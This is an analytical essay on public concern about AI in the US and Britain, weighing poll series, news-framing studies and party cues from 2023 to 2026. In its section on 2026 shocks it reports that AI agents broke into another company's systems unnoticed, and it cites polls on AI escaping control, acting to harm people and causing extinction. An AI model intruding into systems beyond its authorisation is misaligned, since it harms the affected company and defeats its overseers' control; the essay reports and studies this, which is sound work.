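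Most people also expect job losses to fall on others. Over 70% of Americans think AI will reduce the number of jobs, but 27% of workers fear for their own job. Researchers at King's College London found the same gap in Britain in 2026. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 62% of British workers expected automation to destroy more jobs than it created, yet only 25% thought machines would mostly do their own kind of work in 30 years. Concern could grow much further if people are wrong about who will lose work, but it may fade if a decade passes in which AI changes jobs without eliminating many.

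Those who expect concern about AI to last argue that using it shows people how much of their own work it can do and how often it makes mistakes. Use could also reduce concern, since people often relax about a technology once they are used to it, but national figures are at least consistent with the first view. Gallup found that the share of Americans who call themselves knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026, while attitudes got worse. The Next Web (2026) reported Pew figures showing that 21% of American workers used AI in their jobs, up from 16% in 2024, and that far more workers were worried than hopeful about where this would lead. Sanders (2026) reported that Gallup's February poll also showed more frequent use and more alarm about replacement.

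None of this shows that using AI causes worry, because the people who use AI more may not be the ones who became more worried. Asia is among the regions more optimistic about AI, yet in 2023 Ipsos found that people in South Korea and Southeast Asia were about 35 to 40 percentage points more likely than those in most of northwestern Europe and North America to say that AI had significantly changed their daily lives. Familiarity with AI clearly hasn't removed concern in the United States, but it probably isn't a general cause of it.

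Local data centers might also keep people concerned because they are lasting reminders of AI. Opposition to them crosses party lines, and in Ipsos' *Artificial Intelligence*, even Republicans were more likely to oppose building them than to support it. But many opponents may be thinking about water or electricity bills rather than anything an AI system might do. In the 2026 Ipsos survey, 39% of people across 32 countries did not think AI's potential benefits outweighed its environmental costs, a view someone can hold without fearing AI itself. Data centers therefore explain lasting opposition to the industry better than they explain lasting concern about AI risk.

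The last explanation is that repeated incidents remind people of the issue before they forget it. Recorded incidents rose by more than half between 2024 and 2025, but Pew's national figure didn't rise, so new incidents do not simply add to the number of worried people. They could still offset fading concern. If a tenth of worried Americans stopped worrying each year, about 5% of adults would have to become worried each year to keep the share at 52%. The plateau in Pew's table would then look the same as if nobody had changed their mind.

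Even undramatic incidents can have this effect. When Britain's Office for National Statistics asked adults about the negative effects AI could have, 81% mentioned difficulty telling whether news or information is fake, 77% the use of personal data without consent and 63% a greater chance of cybercrime (ONS, 2026). People encounter suspicious videos and scam messages whether or not they follow news about AI. This may be why concern held steady as coverage of AI governance moved away from risk, though no survey has yet followed the same people closely enough to show this.

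### If worry costs nothing

Critics can accept all these figures and still doubt that they matter. Telling an interviewer that AI is worrying takes a few seconds and commits nobody to anything. Half of Britons use AI every week despite their concerns, according to YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*. When ONS asked in June 2026 about important issues facing the country, 88% named the cost of living, 78% the health service and 70% the economy. AI ranks low among American voters' priorities too. Critics can also explain the plateau, since people can easily keep an opinion that never requires them to give anything up. Its stability may show only that nobody has tested it.

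Some people act on their worry about AI. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) found that 42% of people in Britain deliberately limit how much AI they use, mostly because of privacy and security. Sanders also reported that some American workers avoid AI on ethical grounds. Avoiding AI can be a real sacrifice, though usually a small one, and often it isn't a sacrifice. The Next Web reported that 60% of the American adults who don't use chatbots aren't interested in them.

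A better reply is that people can answer sincerely even when they have nothing at stake. If they were just repeating a fashionable complaint, it would be odd for concern to rise 13 points among young adults while falling 12 points among people in their fifties and early sixties, or for fear of obsolescence to rise among graduates just after software became able to do graduates' work. The answers seem to change with people's circumstances, which suggests that they are sincere.

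The critics are right so far about votes. Lasting concern could still matter later if some event moved AI up voters' lists of priorities, because politicians would then face millions of people who had distrusted the technology for years and would need little persuading. But concern can also last for decades without becoming a top priority, as Americans' concern about the environment did.

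## The case that leaders and news media steer concern between benefits and safety

According to the third view, public concern about AI grows when leaders and news media talk about danger and shrinks when they talk about benefits. Concern jumped between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, while researchers and executives were calling for a pause and warning of extinction. Chatbots were also new, so people may have been reacting to the technology itself. But few people had ever studied how an AI system might escape human control, so most could only have learned of that danger from someone else.

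### How leaders and news could change opinion

Frequent news coverage alone can make an issue seem important. Scholars call this agenda setting, a term from a 1972 article by Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw. They asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, about the key issues of the 1968 presidential campaign, and the voters' ranking nearly matched the amount of coverage each issue had received. This doesn't establish whether coverage shaped opinion, since editors also cover what readers already care about. Later research followed opinion over time. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) cites a Swedish study in which issues with more coverage in traditional news media came to seem more important to the public.

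Framing affects how people judge an issue they already have in mind. An article about medical AI might open with a tumor the software caught early or with one it missed. The technology is the same, but a reader who takes a survey afterward will have a different example in mind. Framing can therefore change how concerned people are even if they think about AI no more often than before.

Leaders can also change opinion by taking a side, which gives their supporters a cue. Working out whether advanced AI threatens humanity takes a lot of time, and one person's conclusion changes very little, so people can reasonably adopt the view of someone they trust. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites research suggesting that people do this on issues that divide the parties, and that they then rely less on arguments about the issue itself. Swedish voters in the 1980s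 and 1990s followed their parties' representatives on computers and robotics, a topic close to AI, rather than the other way around, according to research that Bruinsma and colleagues describe.

A party's support for a policy can also turn the other party's voters against it. Ma and Miles (2025) ran two survey experiments that randomly varied the parties' positions on an imaginary free trade agreement. Support fell when people heard that their own party opposed the agreement or that the other party supported it. If people respond to party cues about AI in the same way, a president who praises it could reassure one party's voters and alarm the other's, with little change in the national average level of concern.

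If leaders and news media steer public concern, their cues should matter least where people can judge for themselves. Leaders should therefore have less influence over opinion about local dangers, such as those from a data center being built nearby, than over opinion about distant ones that nobody has seen, such as the escape of a superhuman AI system.

### The news before and after ChatGPT

News about AI did become more focused on danger after ChatGPT appeared. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles from 18 popular English-language news sites, published in the six months before the launch and the six months after. A program labeled the "semantic frames" in every sentence that mentioned AI. A semantic frame is the type of situation a word brings to mind. For example, "warn" implies a speaker, a danger and someone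 to be warned. A semantic frame is narrower than the frame of a whole article, but a program can count it consistently.

The share of articles with at least one frame related to danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Part of that rise could reflect longer discussions of AI, which have more chances to include a dangerous situation. The average number of AI mentions per article grew from 8.8 to 11.8. But danger also rose as a share of all semantic frames, from 1.76% to 2.19%, so the emphasis on danger did increase. The frame for warnings became three times as common.

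The volume of articles on the sites changed much more, from an average of 132 a month to 842. Multiplying by the shares above gives roughly 50 articles a month with a danger frame before the launch and 380 after it. A regular reader would have noticed far more stories about AI's dangers even if the emphasis of each story had stayed the same.

Two people also read 400 of the sentences with danger frames, half from before the launch of ChatGPT and half from after, and judged whether AI was the source of the danger. The share in which it was rose from 35% to 64% according to one reader and from 31% to 67.5% according to the other. Before the launch, the sentences had often presented AI as protection against some other danger. Fraud and abuse explain much of the increase, but vague references to AI's "risks" also roughly doubled. Quotations and mentions of people in charge became more common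 too, which fits the idea that leaders were influencing the coverage. The study can't show that they were, since the launch could have changed both what leaders talked about and what reporters wrote.

News can also emphasize benefits and dangers at once, so more attention to one doesn't have to mean less attention to the other. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes an analysis of 30 years of *New York Times* coverage that found growing concern about losing control of AI alongside hope for uses such as healthcare.

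In Sweden, academics did more than politicians to lead the debate. Bruinsma and colleagues found 74 newspaper opinion pieces about AI, published between 2000 and October 2023, and had three researchers classify them by hand. The main argument concerned a concrete, short-term risk in 31 pieces, a long-term or existential risk in 11, and something other than risk in 32. Academics wrote 31 of the 74 pieces, more than any other group, including 8 of the 11 about long-term risk. No politician wrote about long-term risk, and most of the politicians' pieces didn't argue about risk at all.

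These numbers are small, and one mathematician wrote four of the pieces about long-term risk. But the numbers suggest that "leaders" should include professors and company executives. Internationally, the people warning about extinction in early 2023 were also mostly researchers and heads of AI companies.

### Different outlets, different dangers

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used the language model GPT-4o to find and classify the harms in 12,385 articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Economic, social and environmental harms appeared in 44.6% of the South African articles and 37.3% of the American ones, but in 25.1% of the Israeli ones. The share of articles covering deliberate misuse of AI ranged from 31.1% in the United States to 38.6% in Australia.

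American outlets also differed by political leaning. The table shows the share of articles that mentioned each kind of harm in outlets that the website Media Bias Fact Check rates as left or right. It omits outlets closer to the center.

| Kind of harm | Left outlets | Right outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Economic, social and environmental | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Deliberate misuse | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
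| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

Right-wing outlets wrote more about discrimination than left-wing outlets did, but they often meant discrimination against conservatives. They reported that chatbots were "woke" or favored left-wing newspapers, while left-wing outlets wrote about mortgage software that rejected Black applicants and other applicants of color. Readers of both could end up worried about AI but want opposite things done about it. Polls of general concern don't measure this difference, and leaders of either party can build on the worries their voters already have.

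Extinction and loss of control got much less coverage. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 16,312 articles from 27 countries, all reporting some harm from AI, and found that 7.24% mentioned an existential risk. The share among all AI articles would be lower. Right-wing outlets mentioned existential risk somewhat more often than left-wing ones, at 9.1% against 6.8%. Many Americans tell pollsters they are concerned about existential risk, though it should not be a prominent concern if news coverage determines which AI dangers people think about. Either a small amount of dramatic coverage has a large effect, or people get the idea elsewhere, perhaps from films, social media or the poll question itself.

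Much of the caution in North American coverage of AI may have little to do with AI. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, used language models to extract the lesson of each of 8,924 AI articles from North America, China, India and the Middle East, published up to September 2024. North American articles were the most likely to have a cautionary lesson. They were also the most negative, with an estimated 33% negative in tone, compared with 13% to 15% in the other regions. But North American articles that weren't mainly about AI were negative even more often, at an estimated 41%.

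When Piper and Pearman adjusted for tone, the gap in cautionary lessons between North America and the other regions fell from 15.1 percentage points to 5.0. That adjustment probably removes too much, because an article that warns about AI naturally sounds negative. The comparison with other subjects is more convincing, and suggests that American readers get worrying stories about AI partly because American news is worrying in general, without anyone trying to steer their concern toward safety.

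### From Bletchley to Delhi

Governments changed their emphasis more deliberately, and the names of their meetings and agencies show when. At the British summit in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI systems. The declaration opened with AI's opportunities, but the summit was called to discuss safety. At the next summit, in May 2024, governments issued the Seoul Declaration for "safe, innovative and inclusive AI", which made safety one of three goals. The change was partial, since sixteen companies also signed safety commitments in Seoul.

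By the Paris summit in February 2025, the event's name no longer included "safety", and the final statement was about "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The new American administration had already rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI. Neither the United States nor Britain signed the Paris statement, though Britain complained partly that it didn't address national security enough. Three days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June, the United States turned its own safety institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. India hosted the "AI Impact Summit" in Delhi in February 2026, organized around people, planet and progress.

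The renamed British institute kept studying weapons, cyberattacks and crime but dropped bias and free speech, so not all of this was a turn from danger to benefits. "Security" still implies danger, but the danger comes more from criminals and hostile states than from the technology's unfairness or its makers' mistakes. The American change went further, since the new name has no word for danger.

Leaders' language changed again in September 2026. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown, and Axios reported that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him. On 29 September, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes an executive order from the same day that told federal agencies to use the term "Super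 Intelligence" for AI of any kind. The companies' language had clearly shifted toward danger. The White House's new term is harder to classify because it can sound like a threat or a boast.

Few citizens read summit declarations, so official language would have to reach them mostly through the news. The evidence for this is mixed. Couaran and colleagues' score for risk in news about AI governance fell by almost half between 2024 and 2025, as governments shifted their focus to opportunity. But *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) found that the share of *Wall Street Journal* articles related to AI risk rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, with the sharpest increase after 2022. Coverage of AI policy may have shifted with the officials quoted in it, while business coverage continued to reflect companies and markets.

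### What members of 33 parliaments said about AI

Parliamentary speeches show what politicians emphasize better than summit titles do. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They searched for words related to AI and automation in each language, then used a language model to identify which matching speeches were about work. The model agreed with a human coder 97.8% of the time on whether a speech was about AI and work.

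| | 2023 | 2026 (January to April) |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches about AI, as a share of all speeches | 1.06% | 1.70% |
| Speeches about AI and work, as a share of speeches about AI | 18.0% | 33.8% |

Multiplying the two rows shows that speeches about AI and work tripled, from about 0.19% of all speeches to 0.57%. Politicians kept paying attention to AI during these years, but their focus moved toward jobs, skills and productivity. More than 98% of speeches were about other legislative business.

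When politicians discussed AI and work, they mostly talked about promoting it. Investment and support for adoption made up 55.2% of the responses they proposed, regulation and restriction 21.8%, training 20.6%, and compensation for people who lose out just 2.3%. Parties of the right and center, including the radical right, presented AI as an opportunity in about 80% to 86% of the speeches that took a clear view. Radical-left parties presented it as a threat in about 90% of theirs. Social democrats did both at similar rates. (A speech could do both, so the shares can add up to more than 100%.)

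Parties in government were more likely than opposition parties to describe AI as an opportunity and less likely to describe it as a threat, even after Chueri and Törnberg accounted for ideology, country and year. The difference was smaller than the one between left-wing and right-wing parties, and it doesn't prove that taking office changes anyone's mind. But governments answer for economic growth, so they always have a reason to talk about benefits. If that reason shapes how they describe AI, their emphasis on opportunity in 2025 was closer to normal than their emphasis on safety in 2023.

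The study classified opportunity and threat only in speeches about work, so it can't show how parliaments discussed extinction or fraud. But politicians and the public seem to view AI's effect on work very differently. Speeches in the US Congress leaned strongly toward opportunity, while most Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that public unease may be outpacing parties' positions, though they can't confirm it because the surveys and speeches cover different countries and years. Such a gap should not exist if leaders could easily steer the public toward AI's benefits.

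### How American parties diverged

The best evidence that leaders influence concern comes from comparing Republicans with Democrats. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) reported that the share of Republicans who were more concerned than excited fell from 59% in 2023 to 50% in June 2025, while the share of Democrats rose from 46% to 51%. The Republican decline is what one would expect if Trump's enthusiasm for AI reassured his supporters. The Democratic rise is harder to attribute to him, because 15 of the 20 points gained between 2021 and 2025 came by 2023, when Biden was president.

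Confidence in those responsible for AI changed more. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) gives the share of each party with little or no confidence:

| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
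| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

Most of the change in the first row probably isn't about AI. Voters tend to trust a government that their own party runs, and the presidency changed hands between the two surveys. Trust in foreign regulators also differs by party. Pew found in March 2025 that 54% of Democrats but a third of Republicans trusted the European Union to regulate AI. The second row is more informative, because no election changed who runs the AI companies. Republicans and Democrats had the same low opinion of these companies in 2024 but were 12 points apart in 2026. The national figure was 59% in both years, so it doesn't show this change.

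A poll on company reputations found the same thing for OpenAI, whose score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026). Anthropic's gap was only 1 point in 2026, after Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using its products because it refused to let them be used for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. This fits cue-taking well, since the only company in the group that quarreled with the president was also the only one without a Republican advantage. But the poll hadn't included Anthropic before 2026, so its gap before the quarrel is unknown.

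In a poll covered by The Washington Times, 35% of Democrats and 44% of Republicans said their opinion of AI had become more positive in the past year. The newspaper's summary that Democrats have "almost no favorable view" of AI companies therefore goes too far. Axios (2026) suggests that Trump's embrace of AI may be reassuring Republicans, but also notes that younger voters lean left and worry more about entry-level jobs. Some of the party gap may therefore reflect age.

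Some surveys find little difference between the parties. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* (2026) looked at Ipsos data in February and concluded that AI had not yet become a partisan issue. In June and July, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found that 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected AI's effect on the country to be negative, a difference that could be sampling error. The parties differed much more on particular questions. 58% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected AI to harm the environment, and 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The parties disagreed about the environment and regulation long before chatbots, so voters may be applying those old opinions to AI without any new cues from leaders or news media.

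*What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a study of Germany and the United States, found that supporters of the German Greens and the American Democrats were more likely than other voters to favor four kinds of limits on AI output, including safety measures and the reduction of bias. The study takes this as a sign that party leaders help shape public attitudes, because the pattern matches what those leaders say. But the same pattern would appear if people who already favored such limits had chosen those parties.

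Republican voters have also disagreed with their president on some points. Between the Annenberg center's two surveys in 2026, opposition to new data centers in their own area rose from 39% to 54% among Republicans, although the administration was promoting their construction. That 15-point rise is larger than the margin of error for the change, which is about 8 points after accounting for the surveys' design effect. Among Democrats, opposition rose from 57% to 69%. As expected, leaders' cues seem to have the least influence on opinion about data centers, which people can see for themselves.

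Republicans heard conflicting cues on regulation. Politico's *Poll* (2026) described a split between the White House, which favored deregulation, and state Republicans such as Florida governor Ron DeSantis. Dean Ball, the lead author of the administration's AI plan, told Politico that Republican voters "by and large are not buying" the case for no regulation. In a later AI Policy Institute survey, reported in the Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, 64% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats supported a formal government review of the most advanced models before release. Most Republican local officials had come to support regulation by 2023, according to *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, so the White House was trying to change an opinion that part of its own party already held.

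### Did concern fall when governments turned to opportunity?

If leaders steer public concern about AI, it should have fallen in 2024 and 2025, when their language was optimistic. In Pew Research Center surveys, it fell only 2 points between 2023 and 2025. Britain offers stronger evidence against the view. Its government dropped "safety" from the name of its AI institute, and over roughly the same period the share of Britons who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products fell.

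Gallup's figures fit this case better. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell between 2023 and 2025, as officials shifted their emphasis to opportunity, so leaders' words might explain the fall. Something else must explain the rise that followed, because the share was almost back at its old level by May 2026, four months before companies and the White House changed their language.

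The order of events in 2023 also counts against the view that governments lead opinion. Pew found the jump in concern in a survey that ended in August, and the Bletchley summit took place in November, so governments were responding to a public that was already worried. Researchers and executives had spoken earlier, in March and May, and could have caused some of the jump. But ChatGPT had already been available for months, and no survey separates its effect from theirs.

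In September 2026, industry leaders shifted sharply toward emphasizing AI's dangers, which provides another test of whether they steer public concern. Quinnipiac's poll at the end of that month found no measurable rise since March in the share of people expecting AI to do more harm than good in daily life. The warnings may have affected fear of extinction more than worry about daily life, which would make sense if people rely on leaders mainly for dangers they can't observe. Quinnipiac's 73% figure on threats to human survival can't show whether that fear rose without an earlier result from the same question.

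Supporters of this view could answer that concern would have risen in 2024 and 2025 if governments had kept talking about catastrophe. That is possible, but so many governments changed their emphasis together that no country offers a clean comparison. An influence that only offsets some other, unmeasured force is also hard to distinguish from no influence. The party figures support the view more firmly, because concern changed as predicted, in the expected group and at about the right time. They suggest that leaders had more effect on which Americans were worried than on how many were.

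The change in White House language makes this easier to check in 2027. If Republicans take their cue from Trump, and he keeps to commitments about safety, their concern should rise again from the 50% that Pew found in 2025, and by more than concern among Democrats. If concern moves together in both parties, events or experience with AI would explain the change better than the president's words.

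## Does concern outlast the event that raised it?

Under all three views, a frightening event can raise concern about AI, but the views differ on what happens in the following months. If concern depends on the news, it should rise for a few weeks and then fall most of the way back as reporters move on. If concern is lasting, it might barely move, because most people have already made up their minds, or it might rise and stay at the new level, as it did in 2023. A rise followed by a fall would count against this view. If leaders and news media steer concern, it should stay high while they keep warning and drop when they go back to talking about AI's benefits. It should also change most among people who trust those leaders.

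Two shocks in 2026 let us compare these predictions. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and at first neither company knew. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that in September a researcher left Anthropic because he feared that AI could threaten humanity's existence, and that major AI companies called for slower development. A rise in concern by August would suggest that people were reacting to the agents' actions, while a rise only in September would suggest that they were reacting to the warnings. However, reporters were still writing about the intrusions in September, so the two effects can't be fully separated.

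### What the repeated questions show

Few pollsters asked the same question before and after either event. The table gives four comparisons. The September figures come from Reuters and the Quinnipiac University Poll, and the December figures from 凤凰网's *民调显示46%美国人对黄仁勋持负面看法，逾半数认为AI有害* (2026), a Chinese news site's report on a Reuters/Ipsos poll. The margins don't account for weighting and are calculated on the assumption that each August poll was the same size as the later poll in its row.

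| What people said | Earlier | Later | Change in points | Margin for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is having a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) | +3 | 3.8 |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) | −2 | 3.8 |
| AI is having a positive impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 11% (September 2026) | 13% (December 2026) | +2 | 2.0 |
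| AI is bad for humanity (Reuters/Ipsos) | 47% (August 2025) | 52% (December 2026) | +5 | 2.2 |

Reuters described the 39% as a new high. Ipsos questioned 1,277 adults online over four days ending on 20 September. If the August poll had as many respondents, the standard error of the change is

√(0.36 × 0.64/1277 + 0.39 × 0.61/1277) = 0.019

or 1.9 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of nearly 4 points, which is larger than the 3-point rise. If opinion hadn't changed at all, two polls of this size would still differ by 3 points or more about 12% of the time. The pollster's stated margin of 3 points for the September poll, which is a little wider than the simple formula gives, would raise the margin for the change to about 4.2.

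The "new high" is weak evidence of change, because Reuters/Ipsos began asking the question only in March. If it had asked once a month, September's reading would be the seventh, and the last of seven readings has a one in seven chance of being the highest even when opinion isn't changing.

But the rise could still be real. The two polls are compatible with anything from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of nearly 7, so they were too small to settle the question. With about 2,000 people in each poll, a 3-point rise would have just reached the margin of error.

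Quinnipiac polled once before both events and once after, and its results are harder to reconcile with a large rise. Allowing for sampling error, the share expecting more harm than good could have fallen by up to 6 points or risen by up to 2. Concern could have dipped in the spring and recovered by September, but it probably didn't end up much higher than it started.

In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for slower development. People tend to overstate how closely they follow the news, but even if the true share was half that, tens of millions of Americans had heard the warnings. General concern still moved by only a few points at most. This fits best with the view that most people had already made up their minds, and it counts against the view that leaders can quickly change how worried the whole country is. Such a small rise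 also makes it hard to test whether concern fades.

### The Economist/YouGov polls and the September snapshots

The Economist/YouGov polls, which use YouGov's opt-in panel, also suggest that concern rose. In March, YouGov (2026) reported that 47% of Americans expected AI's effects on society to be mostly or entirely negative and 16% expected mostly or entirely positive effects. In May, 51% were pessimistic about those effects and 71% thought AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). YouGov titled its article on the 18–21 September poll *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

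That agrees with the direction of the Reuters/Ipsos change, but the rise may have started before September. Half the public was already pessimistic two months before the intrusions. By the spring, Gallup and Quinnipiac had also recorded growing worry about AI's overall effects and about jobs. Anyone who compares autumn 2026 with 2025 will include that earlier increase and may wrongly attribute it to the warnings.

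It is also easy to create a false trend by comparing polls whose questions look alike but offer different answers. In *AI poll results 20260402* (2026), a YouGov poll from early April, 31% expected AI's effects on society to be positive, about twice the share in March. Americans almost certainly hadn't become twice as optimistic in four weeks, but the answer choices had changed. The mild favorable answer went from "mostly positive" to "somewhat positive", which takes less enthusiasm to choose, and the middle answer went from "equally positive and negative" to "neither positive nor negative".

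The same mistake could make it look as if the September warnings calmed people. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from 24–28 September, in which 64% said AI was developing too quickly. That is 7 points below the Economist/YouGov figure for May. But AP-NORC recruits its panel at random and YouGov doesn't, and the two polls asked different questions, so the gap can't show a change in opinion. The 64% measures opinion only for that week.

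CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, reports another one-time poll. Most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and Americans wanted to slow AI's development but not stop it. Many people held similar views before September, so the poll's timing doesn't show that the warnings caused this worry, though they may have.

YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* in the week of the warnings. British opinion had been getting more negative since 2023, so some of the increase in worry probably continued that trend.

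### October to December

ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported on an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll taken on 9–13 October, after both events, in which 57% called AI bad for society and 42% good. Asked about a list of possible consequences of AI's growth, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% a high risk of it eliminating many jobs and 33% a high risk of human extinction. The July intrusions, in which AI agents hacked a company, may have put hacking ahead of jobs, but there is no earlier result from the same list, and people worried about cybercrime long before AI agents existed.

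In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,136 people conducted between 2 and 7 December, the share who think AI is bad for humanity was 5 points higher than in August 2025. The sample was large enough to put this rise well beyond the margin of error. The rise is the clearest evidence that concern grew, but it covers sixteen months and can't show when in that period the growth happened.

It doesn't show that concern outlasted the September warnings either, because Americans had another scare in November, when outages disrupted transport and banking systems. 58% of respondents thought AI had probably played a part in the failures that hit email and flights. Someone who stopped worrying about AI in October could have started again in November. The table compares September with December on only one result, the share who see a positive impact on society. That share rose from 11% to 13%, which may be a slight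 recovery in AI's reputation or, once weighting is taken into account, sampling error.

The December poll's results by party support the steering view more clearly. In August 2025, 49% of both Democrats and Republicans thought AI was bad for humanity. By December 2026, 60% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans thought so. Even if each poll included only 1,000 Democrats, the margin of error for their change would be about 4 points, so their 11-point rise is real, while the Republicans' 2-point fall could be chance. According to Newpost.gr's *ΗΠΑ* (2026), a Greek report on the same poll, Democrats were also more worried than Republicans that AI could one day wipe out humanity.

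Other polls show similar differences. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported that the share of liberals with this worry rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in its latest poll, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. In the September Economist/YouGov poll, 53% of Democrats but 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. If the events of 2026 had frightened people directly, concern should have risen in both parties. ABC News noted that President Trump had called warnings about AI a "hoax", which gave Republicans who trust him a reason to ignore them.

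Part of this gap existed before the intrusions, however. Roser gives Pew's figures for June 2026, when 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited. The warnings may have widened this existing gap.

### What experiments on exposure add

Experiments can separate the effect of a warning from that of other events in the same month, which polls can't do, because researchers decide who sees the warning. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They showed participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms to society or emphasized its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophic risks but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried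 them much more throughout.

So news about AI risk can raise concern, at least about the danger it describes. That makes it more plausible that the September warnings raised fear of extinction without changing answers to Quinnipiac's question about daily life. But participants answered soon after reading the headlines, so the experiments don't show how long concern lasts. Everyone in the experiments was also given something to read, whereas in ordinary life many people would have skipped the story.

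Kestin and Soares (2026) studied a much longer exposure in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about a book he co-wrote, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He presented the case for extinction risk for 13 minutes. The Harvard physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions afterward. Before and after the event, attendees chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment. They were told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

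Among the 89 people whose two surveys could be matched, the median answer moved from the range around 50% to the range around 70%. That makes the effect sound bigger than it was, because the middle ranges were 20 points wide and a few people changing their answer was enough to move the median by a whole range. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times. The changes depended heavily on how much people already knew:

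| How much people had heard about the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

If the same pattern holds for the public, the first warnings should change more minds than later ones. That would help explain why concern jumped in 2023, when the arguments were new to most people, but barely moved in September 2026, when they were familiar.

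The audience was far from typical. They had chosen to attend an evening talk about a book on extinction, and about half of the roughly 180 attendees aren't in the matched sample. Their median estimate before the talk was already around 50%, while AI researchers answering a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. There was no control group, so some people may have raised their estimates because they sensed what the speaker, who also co-wrote the study, hoped for. Newcomers left with higher estimates and much more confidence in them, but the second survey came straight after the event, and there was no later survey to show whether these changes lasted.

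### What a quiet year would show

The best test would be a year without major AI accidents or prominent warnings, in which pollsters kept asking the same questions. The Reuters/Ipsos question about AI's impact on society is the most promising, because the pollster asked it in consecutive months and recorded a possible rise. A single poll of 1,277 people is too small, but researchers could combine three monthly polls into a quarterly figure based on about 3,800 people. The margin of error for a change between two quarters would then be about 2.2 points before weighting. If the negative share stayed near 39% through four quiet quarters, concern would have outlasted the events. If it drifted back to 36% or lower, that would be the first good evidence for the fading view based on concern itself rather than news coverage.

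Other series would help with particular parts of the question:

- Pew's 2027 survey would show whether concern settled above the 52% of June 2026, but it would miss a rise that came and went within the year.
- The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) repeats a core set of AI questions that the center first asked in February and March 2026 and asked again in June and July, with about 1,300 people each time. Another wave would allow a comparison with opinion before September.
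- The Economist/YouGov (2026) returned to the pace of AI development in its poll of 20–23 November. Polls this frequent could catch a short-lived rise, though they rely on an opt-in panel.
- Our World in Data points to two long-running YouGov series, on workers' worry about automation and on whether robots will ever surpass human intelligence. They are good for slow changes but don't ask about AI escaping human control.

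Repeating Quinnipiac's question about threats to human survival would be the most useful addition, because that question comes closest to what the September warnings were about.

If concern fell during a quiet year, the cause could still be either reduced news coverage or leaders talking less about danger, since both would probably happen at the same time. Comparing Republicans with Democrats could again help separate the two explanations.

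If new events occur in 2027, researchers could measure directly how concern fades by repeating Hoes and Gilardi's experiment and interviewing the same participants again after one, three and six months. Those events would affect both the people who had read headlines about catastrophe and the people who hadn't, so any remaining difference between the groups would come from the headlines.

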